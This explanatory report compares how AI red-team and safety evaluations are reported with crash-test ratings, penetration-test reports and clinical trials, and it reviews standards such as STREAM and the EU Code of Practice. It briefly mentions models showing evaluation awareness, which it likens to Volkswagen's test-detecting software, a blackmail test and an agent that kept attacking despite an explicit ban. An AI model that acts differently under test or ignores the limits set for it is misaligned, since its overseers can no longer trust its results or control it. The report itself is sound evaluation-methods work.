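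The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, tests crashes that involve only part of the car's front. In the moderate overlap test, 40% of the car's width strikes a crushable barrier at 40 mph (IIHS, *About our tests*). In the small overlap test, 25% strikes a rigid barrier at the same speed. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), the rating depends on the dummy's measurements, how far the structure intrudes into the cabin, and how well the restraints controlled the dummy's movement. The four grades are good, acceptable, marginal and poor.

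In 2026, the European programme, Euro NCAP, kept an offset test at 50 km/h, in which the car collides with a moving trolley that has a crushable face, but replaced a 50 km/h full-width test with one at 35 km/h. Ellway, Sandner and colleagues explain in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* that many injuries, particularly to elderly people, happen in common, less severe crashes.

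### From a dummy's chest to a star

Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact Protocol* (2026) shows how a measurement becomes a rating. For the driver's chest in the offset test, it sets an upper and a lower limit for how far the dummy's ribs may compress, and divides the range between them into three equal bands.

| Chest compression | Share of the points |
|---|---|
| Under 35 mm | 100% |
| 35 to 43.3 mm | 80% |
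| 43.3 to 51.7 mm | 40% |
| 51.7 to 60 mm | 20% |
| 60 mm or more | 0% |

If the dummy's chest compresses by 45 mm, the car gets 40% of the 1.25 points available for the chest and abdomen, or 0.5 points, unless another measurement for the same region scores lower. If the inspectors find that the chest hit the steering wheel, they deduct a further 20% of the maximum, which leaves 0.25 points.

These points go into a crash protection score out of 100, to which the offset test contributes up to 20. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) requires at least 80 for five stars. It also sets minimums for safe driving, crash avoidance and safety after a crash. The weakest of the four areas determines the stars, although a small number of points can be moved between neighbouring areas. A car that meets every minimum still can't get more than four stars if the driver's chest scores zero. An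 average attack success rate has no such safeguard, so a model could have a low average and still fail nearly every time on one kind of harm.

The limits are tied to a stated risk of injury. Ellway and colleagues report that, for an older type of dummy, 42 mm of compression represented a 25% risk of serious chest injury. The limits also depend on whom the test is meant to protect. The 60 mm limit is for a 45-year-old, while the 35 km/h test uses the same dummy with a 54 mm limit because that limit is for a 65-year-old. An AI judge's score of six out of ten usually isn't tied to a known amount of harm.

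Manufacturers also contribute to the result. They may submit predictions for every dummy before the laboratory begins preparing the tests. If a measurement is within a quarter of a band's width of the prediction (about 2 mm for the chest), Euro NCAP uses the prediction. In the example, a manufacturer that predicted 43 mm would get 80% of the points for a measurement of 45 mm instead of 40%. This rule avoids disputes over random variation between tests, but it can reward slightly optimistic predictions. Manufacturers also supply the sled-test and computer simulation data that account for 10 of the 40 points for frontal crashes.

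### What a buyer may compare

NHTSA tells buyers to compare frontal ratings only between vehicles whose weights are within 250 pounds of each other. The reason is the conservation of momentum. When a car hits a fixed barrier at 35 mph, its speed changes by about 35 mph, as it would in a head-on crash with an identical car. If two cars of different weights meet head-on at the same speed v and lock together, the first car's speed changes by

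2v × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂),

where m₁ is its own mass and m₂ is the other car's. At 35 mph, a 3,000-pound car that hits a 6,000-pound pickup changes speed by about 47 mph, while the pickup changes speed by only 23 mph. If the other vehicle weighs 3,250 pounds, the changes are about 36 and 34 mph. A small car and a large pickup can both have five stars, but the people in the small car would be in much more danger if the two collided.

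NHTSA's side ratings don't have this restriction, because the same 3,000-pound barrier hits every vehicle at 38.5 mph. Readers can use the rule for frontal ratings to see which comparisons the test can support. The conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set for comparing attack success rates serve the same purpose.

Readers also need to know when a car was rated. According to Euro NCAP, its criteria become stricter every three years. Euro NCAP's *How to read the stars* explains that even an unchanged car's rating expires after six years, because safety standards have changed. Two five-star ratings under the 2026 rules may not be equivalent either, because one threshold rises in stages to give manufacturers time to adjust. Five stars require 60% of the points for safe driving in 2026, 70% in 2027 and 80% after that. NHTSA's *2011-Newer Vehicles* similarly warns against comparing ratings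 from before and after the agency made its tests tougher in 2011.

A change in scoring can alter a rating without another crash test. Grimes (2024) reports in *IIHS Crash Test Rating Criteria Update Leads to Rating Changes* that IIHS changed the ratings of 13 vehicles when it began to account for where the shoulder belt lay on the rear dummy's chest. IIHS added a note to an older press release saying that the Toyota RAV4 had dropped from acceptable to marginal. AI developers could add similar notes to old results when they change a judge.

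Readers also need to know which version of the car the rating covers. Since 2016, Euro NCAP has allowed a car to have two ratings, one with standard equipment and one with an optional safety pack. Separate results for an AI model with and without its safeguards would serve the same purpose.

### Do the ratings predict what happens on the road?

In *Developments in car crash safety*, Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues compared Euro NCAP ratings with Swedish records of 202,360 two-car crashes and 57,863 injured people. The risk of serious or fatal injury was 22% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars (give or take 4 percentage points), and the risk of death was 40% lower (give or take 16). In an earlier study of car-to-car crashes, Tingvall and a colleague (2002) found that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating, but cautioned that the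 correlation might be weaker for individual models.

IIHS found that drivers of vehicles rated good in the small overlap test were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The study adjusted for vehicle type, vehicle weight and driver characteristics. It included all frontal crashes because federal records don't identify small overlap crashes, so the benefit in small overlap crashes is probably larger. An earlier IIHS study of side crashes found a 70% lower risk of death in vehicles rated good than in those rated poor.

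Studies have not always found that better crash-test ratings go with fewer deaths or severe injuries. A Virginia Commonwealth University study found that frontal ratings predicted driver deaths in passenger cars but not in trucks (Insurance Journal, 2007). Researchers found no statistically significant link between Euro NCAP scores and deaths or severe injuries among 1,259 people in British frontal crashes similar to the Euro NCAP test, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a real benefit.

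The largest claim comes from Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*. They estimated that the tests saved 48,352 lives in the United States from 1999 to 2024, based on how many more people would have died if the share of vehicles rated good had stayed at its starting level. This is weaker evidence than the adjusted studies because vehicles with better ratings may have other safety improvements, and their drivers may behave differently. For example, people in vehicles with worse ratings wore seat belts less often. When the researchers analysed people with and without belts separately, the estimate fell from 52,937 to 48,352, partly because this analysis left out deaths where belt use was unknown. They did not adjust for driver age or vehicle weight, and they work for the organisation whose programme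 they assessed.

Studies in two countries link better ratings to fewer deaths, so buyers have a reason to care about the test results even though they will probably never be in a crash exactly like the test.

### Cars built for the test

When IIHS introduced the driver-side small overlap test in 2012, about 10% of the vehicles it tested earned a good rating. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one performed well enough for a good rating, and the others ranged from poor to acceptable. Some manufacturers had strengthened only the driver's side. IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017, and by 2023 nearly every vehicle it tested earned a good rating on both sides.

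Once every car gets the top grade, the grade can't help a buyer choose. According to IIHS (2026), every car was getting the top grade in each of its original crash tests by the time it updated or dropped them. In 2022 it added a rear-seat dummy to the moderate overlap test, and only two of the first 15 small SUVs earned a good rating. The old test had helped make front seats safer, but it gave buyers no information about the back seat. The perfect scores of recent Claude models on the blackmail test have the same limitation.

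### Volkswagen's software

A manufacturer can also make a product perform well only during tests. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, and nobody needs to steer. The software identified these conditions from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, then turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

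Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Repeating the laboratory test more carefully would not have exposed the deception.

This kind of cheating is harder in a crash test, because a car's steel frame bends the same way whether or not the crash is a test. But some modern restraint systems adjust to the person in the seat, and their sensors may not recognise a dummy as a person. Euro NCAP lets testers set the occupant type manually in such cars. Language models can develop evaluation awareness without anyone programming it, so a model may behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did, even if its developer never intended it to.

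### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI testers have no agreed equivalent of the 35 mph barrier test. Crash testers could settle on a few standard crashes because cars keep colliding in similar ways. But people who attack an AI system look for its weaknesses and change their methods when one stops working. Fixed tests are therefore better suited to failures that happen without an attacker, such as an agent hiding a mistake from its user.

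Publishing the test also affects cars and AI models differently. A manufacturer that reads Euro NCAP's protocol and builds a stronger car has made it safer in that kind of crash, but a developer that trains a model on published test prompts may improve its answers to those prompts and little else. AI testers therefore have a reason to keep some of their material secret, although readers then can't check it.

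AILuminate, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, is probably the closest AI counterpart to a crash rating. MLCommons tests chatbots with a standard set of prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, keeps the official prompts hidden, and converts the share of unsafe answers into one of five grades from poor to excellent. FAR.AI's leaderboard of jailbreak costs also applies one fixed procedure to every model, and it gives results in dollars, which are easier to interpret than a grade.

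The main thing AI evaluations lack is a check against real use. OpenAI's comparison of its tests with ChatGPT traffic is a start, but it covered only one company's product, and the adversarial test predicted changes in real use about as well as guessing. For rare, severe harms, AI researchers have nothing like the US government's census of fatal road crashes.

Researchers also have less time to check whether an AI test predicts harm. IIHS checked a test introduced in 2012 against crashes from 2012 to 2020, but AI developers may replace a model within months. Researchers would therefore have to check whether a test's scores predicted harm across many earlier models, and keep the test stable enough for the result to apply to the next model.

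## What do penetration-test reports tell their readers?

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system to find weaknesses that a real attacker could use. Unlike a crash-test laboratory, which runs the same tests on every car, a penetration tester tries something else when an attack fails. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. After a successful attack, the testers often return to discovery. They might find a password on one machine, use it to enter a second, and search that one for a way into a third.

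In a vulnerability scan, a program looks for known flaws, usually within minutes for each machine. A penetration test is mainly manual and may take days or weeks, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), written for companies that handle payment cards. Sending a model a fixed list of harmful prompts is closer to a scan, while having an expert adapt to each refusal is closer to a penetration test.

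### What both sides agree beforehand

Before the test, the system's owner and the testers sign rules of engagement. NIST's template covers the systems the testers may attack, an "exclude list" of those they may not, the permitted techniques, the hours, the people to contact and the conditions for stopping. *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* (PTES) adds start and end dates and the pretexts testers may use to trick staff. The rules protect outsiders and show a reader what the testers were not allowed to try.

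Such a document would have exposed some of the gaps in the instructions behind the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident. But written rules may not be enough for AI agents. In the later simulations, Mythos 5 sometimes continued its attack despite an explicit ban, so testers of agents also need technical barriers around the excluded systems.

The owner decides how much to tell the testers. They get no information in a black-box test, some details of the network and applications in a grey-box test, and full details in a white-box test. A black-box test may be less realistic than it sounds, because a real attacker may have months to gather those details. The PCI Security Standards Council considers black-box tests of little value for its purposes, because testers must spend time and money finding out what the owner could have told them.

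The council also recommends configuring automatic defences, such as a firewall that blocks suspicious web traffic, so that they don't interfere with the test. The results then show how well the services behind the firewall would hold up if it failed. AI testers switch off filters for a similar reason. A penetration-test report should record how the defences were configured, since a flaw found while the firewall was not blocking the tests may be harder to reach in normal operation.

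Security testers also encounter evaluation awareness in people. Scarfone and colleagues warn that administrators sometimes tighten a system's settings before an assessment and restore the old ones afterwards. They recommend giving no advance notice. Withholding notice is less effective with a language model, which can infer from the scenario itself that it is being tested.

### A summary for managers and a record for engineers

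PTES's *Reporting* guidelines divide the report into two parts. The executive summary gives the purpose of the test, how far the testers got, the overall risk, the causes and a prioritised plan for fixing them. The technical report gives the scope, the methods and the steps of each attack, with evidence such as screenshots. To make those steps traceable, Scarfone and colleagues ask testers to log every action with the date and time, the tester's name, the machines involved, the tool and the command.

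Suppose testers find that the update page on a clinic's booking server runs commands from anyone on the clinic's network without requiring a login. The two parts of the report might describe the finding like this.

| | Executive summary | Technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Anyone on the clinic's network could read, change or delete every booking | The update page runs commands without checking for a login |
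| Evidence | The testers changed a dummy patient's appointment | Each request and reply, with times and screenshots |
| Cause | Nobody is responsible for installing updates | The server runs version 2.1, and version 2.3 fixes the flaw |
| Recommendation | Put someone in charge of updates | Install 2.3 and restrict access to the update page |

An engineer could repeat the attack from the right-hand column. A director couldn't, but would learn from the middle column that installing one update won't solve the underlying problem. PTES likewise distinguishes systemic issues, such as a poor process for updates, from symptoms, such as a missing update on one machine.

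A good report also includes what didn't work. PTES calls for a list of the targets that testers could not exploit, and Scarfone and colleagues want reports on social engineering to cover both successful and unsuccessful tactics. The PCI Security Standards Council's outline includes a statement of limitations, which records restrictions such as fixed testing hours. These entries help readers judge a null result, which depends on the testers' effort.

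### Scoring the clinic's flaw

Testers often rank their findings with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains. Version 4.0 gives scores from 0 to 10. The base score describes the flaw itself, wherever someone has installed the software. For the booking server, the base values are:

AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:H/VI:H/VA:H/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N

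The first five values mean that an attacker can reach the flaw over a network such as the internet (AV:N) and needs no complicated method (AC:L), special conditions (AT:N), account (PR:N) or action by a user (UI:N). The three Hs mean a high impact on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the server. The last three values mean that the attack doesn't affect other systems. This combination scores 9.3, which is rated critical.

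The clinic can then add a threat value, which describes what attackers are doing with the flaw, and environmental values, which describe the clinic's own set-up. The threat value would be E:P if someone had published sample attack code but nobody had reported an attack. The environmental values would include MAV:A because the server is reachable only from the local network.

| Score | Information included | Result |
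|---|---|---|
| CVSS-B | The flaw alone | 9.3 (critical) |
| CVSS-BT | Sample attack code is public, with no reported attacks | 8.9 (high) |
| CVSS-BTE | The server is reachable only from the clinic's network | 7.4 (high) |

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification replaces missing threat and environmental values with the worst case. anpa1200, an unofficial guide for practitioners, notes that an organisation that never sets the threat value for 500 flaws scores all 500 as though attackers were already exploiting them. Local conditions can also raise a score. If the clinic's server were on the open internet and controlled drug pumps, so that an attack could injure patients, the score would rise above 8.9.

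Software vendors and researchers supply the base values, but only the organisation that uses the software can supply the rest (Rapid7, 2023). AI developers and their customers are in a similar position. A developer can measure how often a planted instruction hijacks its agent, but doesn't know whether a customer will connect the agent to a calendar or the company's bank account. The customer has to adjust for that, and can do so only if the report states which tools and permissions the test used.

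### Why a severity score is not a probability of harm

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that base scores measure severity, not risk, and that nobody should assess risk with them alone. To build the scale, FIRST had experts compare groups of similar flaws and rank them by severity. A score of 7.4 therefore does not mean a 74% chance of an attack, and a flaw that scores 8 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 4. Many organisations still use base scores alone to assess risk. Christopher Turner, an adviser at NIST, says in README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed* that relying only on the base values is "simply incorrect".

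Two hypothetical flaws show how severity can differ from risk. The first has a base score of 9.3 but is on a spare server with no valuable data. Attackers have a 1% chance of exploiting it in a year, and the damage would be $10,000, so the expected loss is $100 a year. The second has a base score of 5.3 but affects the payroll system, where the yearly chance is 20% and the damage would be $200,000. Its expected loss is $40,000 a year, yet a company that fixed flaws strictly in order of base score would fix the first one before it.

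PTES therefore has testers estimate separately how often incidents will occur and how much loss each will cause. FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which separately estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within 30 days.

Unlike a CVSS score, an attack success rate in an AI report measures how often failures occur under test conditions, but not how severe they are. A model that insults users in 5% of attempts gets the same figure as one that gives usable weapons advice in 5%. A reader deciding what to fix first needs to know how bad the failure is and how often it would occur in use, and neither measure provides both.

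### Retests and expiry dates

Once the owner has fixed the flaws, the testers try the same attacks again. Scarfone and colleagues consider it necessary to repeat the original test exactly to verify a fix, and the PCI Security Standards Council suggests a new test if the repairs take so long that the system has changed. Some organisations make retesting compulsory. The University of South Carolina's *Penetration Testing Standard* requires its units to correct every exploitable flaw from a test and request a retest.

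A passed retest covers only the attacks it included. The council warns that a test may find one instance of a flaw in a web application and miss others like it, so the owner should look for the same mistake elsewhere. Scarfone and colleagues note that real attackers, unlike testers, can take as long as they need, and they call an assessment a "snapshot of security at a given point in time". The council's rules therefore call for a new test at least once a year and after any significant change.

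An EU law on the resilience of financial firms requires those that regulators select, including banks, to undergo a more demanding test at least every three years, according to the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). Under TIBER-EU, the ECB's framework for these tests, attackers use intelligence about real threats to plan realistic attacks on live systems. The active part of the test lasts at least 12 weeks, according to the unofficial guide *DORA TLPT*.

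After the test, the attackers write a red team report and the bank's defenders write a blue team report. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) makes these reports the basis for the two teams to go through the attack again together, before the summary report is written. The bank can then compare each step of the attack with what its staff noticed at the time. Testers of AI agents could likewise compare the agent's actions with the monitor's alerts.

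### How close the comparison is

Of the three fields, penetration testing is the most like AI red teaming, because testers in both search for failures and adapt as they go. Penetration-test reports also work well for showing that a failure is possible. They describe a way in, with evidence, and usually have no reason to include a success rate. An AI red team that has found one serious jailbreak could report it the same way, without calculating a rate.

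Retesting is harder for AI. The clinic's update page runs commands every time, so one failed repeat after the fix is good evidence that the attack no longer works. Some software flaws depend on timing and are harder to trigger reliably. A jailbreak may work in only some attempts. If it worked 30% of the time before the fix and the fix changed nothing, five repeats would all fail 17% of the time, because 0.7⁵ is about 0.17. Testers need nine failed repeats to bring that chance below 5%. For an attack that worked 2% of the time, they need 149 failed repeats.

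An engineer can often fix a software flaw for every attacker at once by correcting the faulty line of code, but training a model to refuse one jailbreak may leave it vulnerable to a reworded version and may change its behaviour elsewhere. A useful AI retest therefore includes the original attack, new variations on it, and ordinary requests that the model should still answer.

The two kinds of report also have different readers. Scarfone and colleagues advise owners to restrict access to penetration reports, because the details would show an attacker how the system is laid out. The readers are mostly managers and engineers who know the system and can question the testers. Journalists, customers and legislators read AI findings as outsiders, often with no access to the technical record. Some AI findings are also hazardous, so publishing everything isn't always the answer.

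### Adapting the format to AI

Security organisations have begun to write similar guidance for AI tests. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guides, released one on red-teaming generative AI in January 2025. The guide (OWASP, 2025) has separate checklists for the model, its implementation, the whole system and its use by people and agents, which helps readers tell whether a failure came from the model or from the product around it.

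OWASP's *AI security testing* advises testers of AI agents to set a minimum coverage in advance and to report any kind of threat they didn't test. It treats gaps in coverage as findings, which goes further than the usual statement of limitations because someone then has to decide whether to close each gap.

In 2026 OWASP released a more practical manual for public comment. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to it, describes eight phases, from planning and rules of engagement to repairs. The manual's metrics include the attack success rate, the judge's false-positive rate and pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. It also recommends turning successful attacks into regression tests, which developers rerun automatically whenever they change the system. These tests are good at catching old attacks that start working again but can miss new versions of them.

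Commercial tools have copied the two-layer report. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* describes a PDF summary for executives and a spreadsheet for practitioners detailing every attack attempt. An engineer can use the spreadsheet to count the failures again under a different rule, which isn't possible from a single percentage.

According to NeuralTrust, the OWASP manual addresses executives, engineers and compliance staff. The general public is not among them. An executive who doesn't know what "attack success rate" means can ask the testers, but a reader of a published system card needs the card to state the definition, the denominator and the test conditions.

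## What do AI reporting standards ask for, and do reports comply?

In 2025, AI developers had no widely used standard for reporting their tests of dangerous abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. STREAM stands for Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, which are also called system cards. Like the CONSORT checklist for clinical trials, STREAM covers what a report contains rather than how good the test was.

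### What STREAM requires

The first version has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The kind of attacker and weapon the test is about |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How often the graders agreed with one another |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards and the tools provided |
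| Model performance | 3 | The average score, its uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well human experts did on the same test |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | The results that would have led to a different conclusion |

Some of the 28 criteria apply only when people mark the answers and others only when a model does, so no single test has to meet them all. Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth one. For a test with an AI judge, for example, the minimum is to state whether anyone compared the judge with human experts or another automated judge. Full credit also requires a statistic showing how well they agreed, or a reason for not making the comparison.

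One criterion is that a report should explain what a score would show about the model. In an invented example, a developer declares before testing that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it has them, because multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work. Because the developer declares this before testing, readers can be sure that it didn't choose the cut-off to suit the result.

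McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They also had five people use a late draft to grade two real reports, then clarified its wording so that different graders would reach similar scores.

STREAM covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge and skill. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of its criteria to matter for red teaming too, but warn that they are not sufficient. The checklist has no item for how many scenarios the testers discarded, which options they made unavailable to the model, or whether the model recognised the test. As of early December 2026, McCaslin and colleagues do not appear to have published a later version or an extension to red teaming.

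### How three system cards scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write the standard. They chose some of the most detailed reports of spring 2025 and sent their gradings to the companies for comment. The companies published these reports before STREAM existed.

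In the o3 report, one test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and another met 8 of 22. No test met more than 11 of 23 in the Claude report or more than 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. The developers could improve by adopting one another's reporting practices, since 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met in at least one report. No report met any of the other seven. For example, none printed a sample question, fully described how the testers had elicited the model's abilities, or specified which results would have changed the conclusion.

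Such omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. It used a version with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had hidden a real improvement, and OpenAI's report did not warn readers that the format might matter.

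The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the rest. One of these comparisons is uneven because the experts took a harder version of the test. Even so, comparing the model with experts gives a very different impression of the danger than comparing it with earlier models.

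These scores are for three reports from early 2025. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed, so system cards from 2026 may score higher.

### An audit of 102,000 results

Developers have rarely adopted the forms that researchers design for them, so Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) wrote software, described in *Evaluation Cards*, that collects published results and flags what is missing. It shows each record in separate views for researchers and lay readers. They used it to audit about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

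In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on output length was missing in 95.6% of cases and the temperature in 93.9%. Both can affect a result considerably, as the length limit did in the judging experiment by Lynch and colleagues.

Developers' own results were the least complete. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, the software found results from both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

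For 98.2% of the combinations, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for random variation.

The "one party" may not be the developer. Reuel and colleagues found that only 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks came from the developer alone, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks of AI agents.

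All these figures cover benchmarks in general, many of which test skills such as mathematics or programming, so they can't show how often red-team reports leave out their settings. The software also relies on leaderboards and shared databases, so it may count a setting as missing when the original paper gives it in an appendix.

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) designed a short summary of a model's test results, with space for outside risk assessments. They also want developers to provide a form for disputing claims and to name the team that must respond. When they filled in a card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model, they had nothing to enter under safety tests or outside assessments. Audit Cards, a separate proposal that McCaslin and colleagues mention as a forerunner of STREAM, record the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the evaluators' resources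 and whether anyone independent reviewed the work.

### Binding rules and voluntary ones

The EU's AI Act legally requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Article 55 requires them to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing. The experts who led the drafting of the accompanying safety rules said in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

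Those accompanying rules are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act. The Act still applies to companies that don't sign the Code. The European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed.

A company that signs agrees to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report when it releases a model. The text published by the European Commission (2025) is not limited to benchmarks. The report must contain:

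- every evaluation result relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, with an account of how the testers ran the test, scored it and elicited the model's abilities;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully elicited;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks;
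- the access and resources that internal and outside testers had;
- the foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for releasing the model would no longer hold.

The company must also update the report if something undermines that case, such as new tools or a serious incident. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report every six months and list what changed and why.

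These requirements would answer many of a reader's questions about an adversarial evaluation, but most readers will never see the full reports. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies publish only a summary, with "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the full reports comply, although the AI Office can.

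The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, a company may go without them if its model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort. A company that uses an exception must justify it in the Model Report. Under the Code, companies may not retaliate against outside evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not block those evaluators from publishing their findings for more than 30 business days.

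Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require safety measures or have a model withdrawn. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers only when these don't resolve a case. How closely it can examine the reports will depend partly on how many staff it has. The people who led the drafting recommended 100 for its AI safety unit.

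California has a binding law too, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. As passed in 2025, it requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* draws on this law and the EU Code to show how a developer might set out its safety procedures.

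Evaluation guidance from NIST, a US federal agency, is voluntary. One draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. It applies only to automated benchmarks, though NIST expects to produce guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. A second draft, described in NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. It is more flexible than the first, so it is less likely to produce reports that readers can compare.

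The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science explicitly excludes red teaming, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. Official guidance is therefore most detailed for the tests that are easiest to standardise. Red teams would still benefit from the guide's recommendation that evaluators who revise a test as they go record each change, their reason for it and its effect on the results. For the blackmail study, such a record would show how the blackmail rate rose as the testers rewrote the prompts.

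Canada, a member of the network, has published broader advice that covers adversarial tests as well as benchmarks. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists the minimum that evaluators should report: the purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

### AI reports beside those of other fields

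The table compares AI reports with reports from the three older fields. For the older fields, it shows what their standards require or what is normal practice, but individual reports can fall short, as the COMPare study found for clinical trials. The last column shows common practice in AI.

| | Clinical trial | Crash test | Penetration test | AI report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The treatment, the comparison and who could take part | A public protocol, down to the position of the dummy | Each step of the attack, in a private report | Often a summary, though Anthropic released the code for its blackmail study |
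| Effort | Number of participants, length of follow-up and how researchers looked for harms | The same procedure for every car | Dates, methods, restrictions and failed attempts | Often a single figure, such as hours spent |
| Counting rule | A main outcome named in advance, with every participant accounted for | Public limits for each measurement | Flaws ranked by severity, usually with no rate | An attack success rate, which testers define in different ways |
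| Base rate | A comparison group | Separate studies of real crashes | A separate estimate of how often incidents will occur | Seldom given, though OpenAI has compared some results with ChatGPT traffic |
| Deployment conditions | Where the trial took place and how participants received the treatment | The version of the car and its equipment | Which defences were on and what the testers knew | The model version and active safeguards, in the better reports |
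| Advance registration | A public, dated register | Public tests and scoring rules | A scope agreed in private | Almost none |
| Independent checking | Journal reviewers, and outsiders who compare the report with the plan | The rating organisation runs the main tests | Often outside testers, with a retest after repairs | Some outside tests, which the EU Code requires with exceptions |

AI reports are furthest behind on advance registration, which red teams could do without publishing their attacks beforehand. They could publicly register their definition of a successful attack and the kind of terms that penetration testers agree with a client, such as targets, dates and stopping conditions. Readers could then see whether a team had stopped early or changed what it counted as a success.

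Independent checking is harder to arrange, because outsiders need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model or one without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessments complement internal ones but don't replace them, since a company's own staff know the system best. That is a good reason to involve both, but readers still need to know who produced each result.

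### Objections to fuller disclosure

Some details in a report could help attackers, because a complete account of a successful jailbreak tells readers how to repeat it, and the questions in a biological weapons test may contain dangerous information. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada suggests preparing different versions for different readers. The developer would get the full findings to fix the problem, trusted bodies such as government institutes would get sensitive material under controls, and the public would get a general description.

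STREAM adds third-party attestation, in which a developer leaves the hazardous details out of its system card, gives them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement about them. STREAM also shows how to publish a sample question safely. Its invented example blacks out the pathogen and the laboratory steps, but readers can still see what kind of task it is and that its difficulty is about average for the test.

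The value of an attestation depends on what the third party did, so the system card should report that work and who paid for it. "The institute received the prompts" is a much weaker statement than "The institute reran the test and got a similar result". Danger to the public doesn't justify most omissions, because an attacker gains little from knowing how many runs the testers did, how often the judge was wrong or how many scenarios they discarded.

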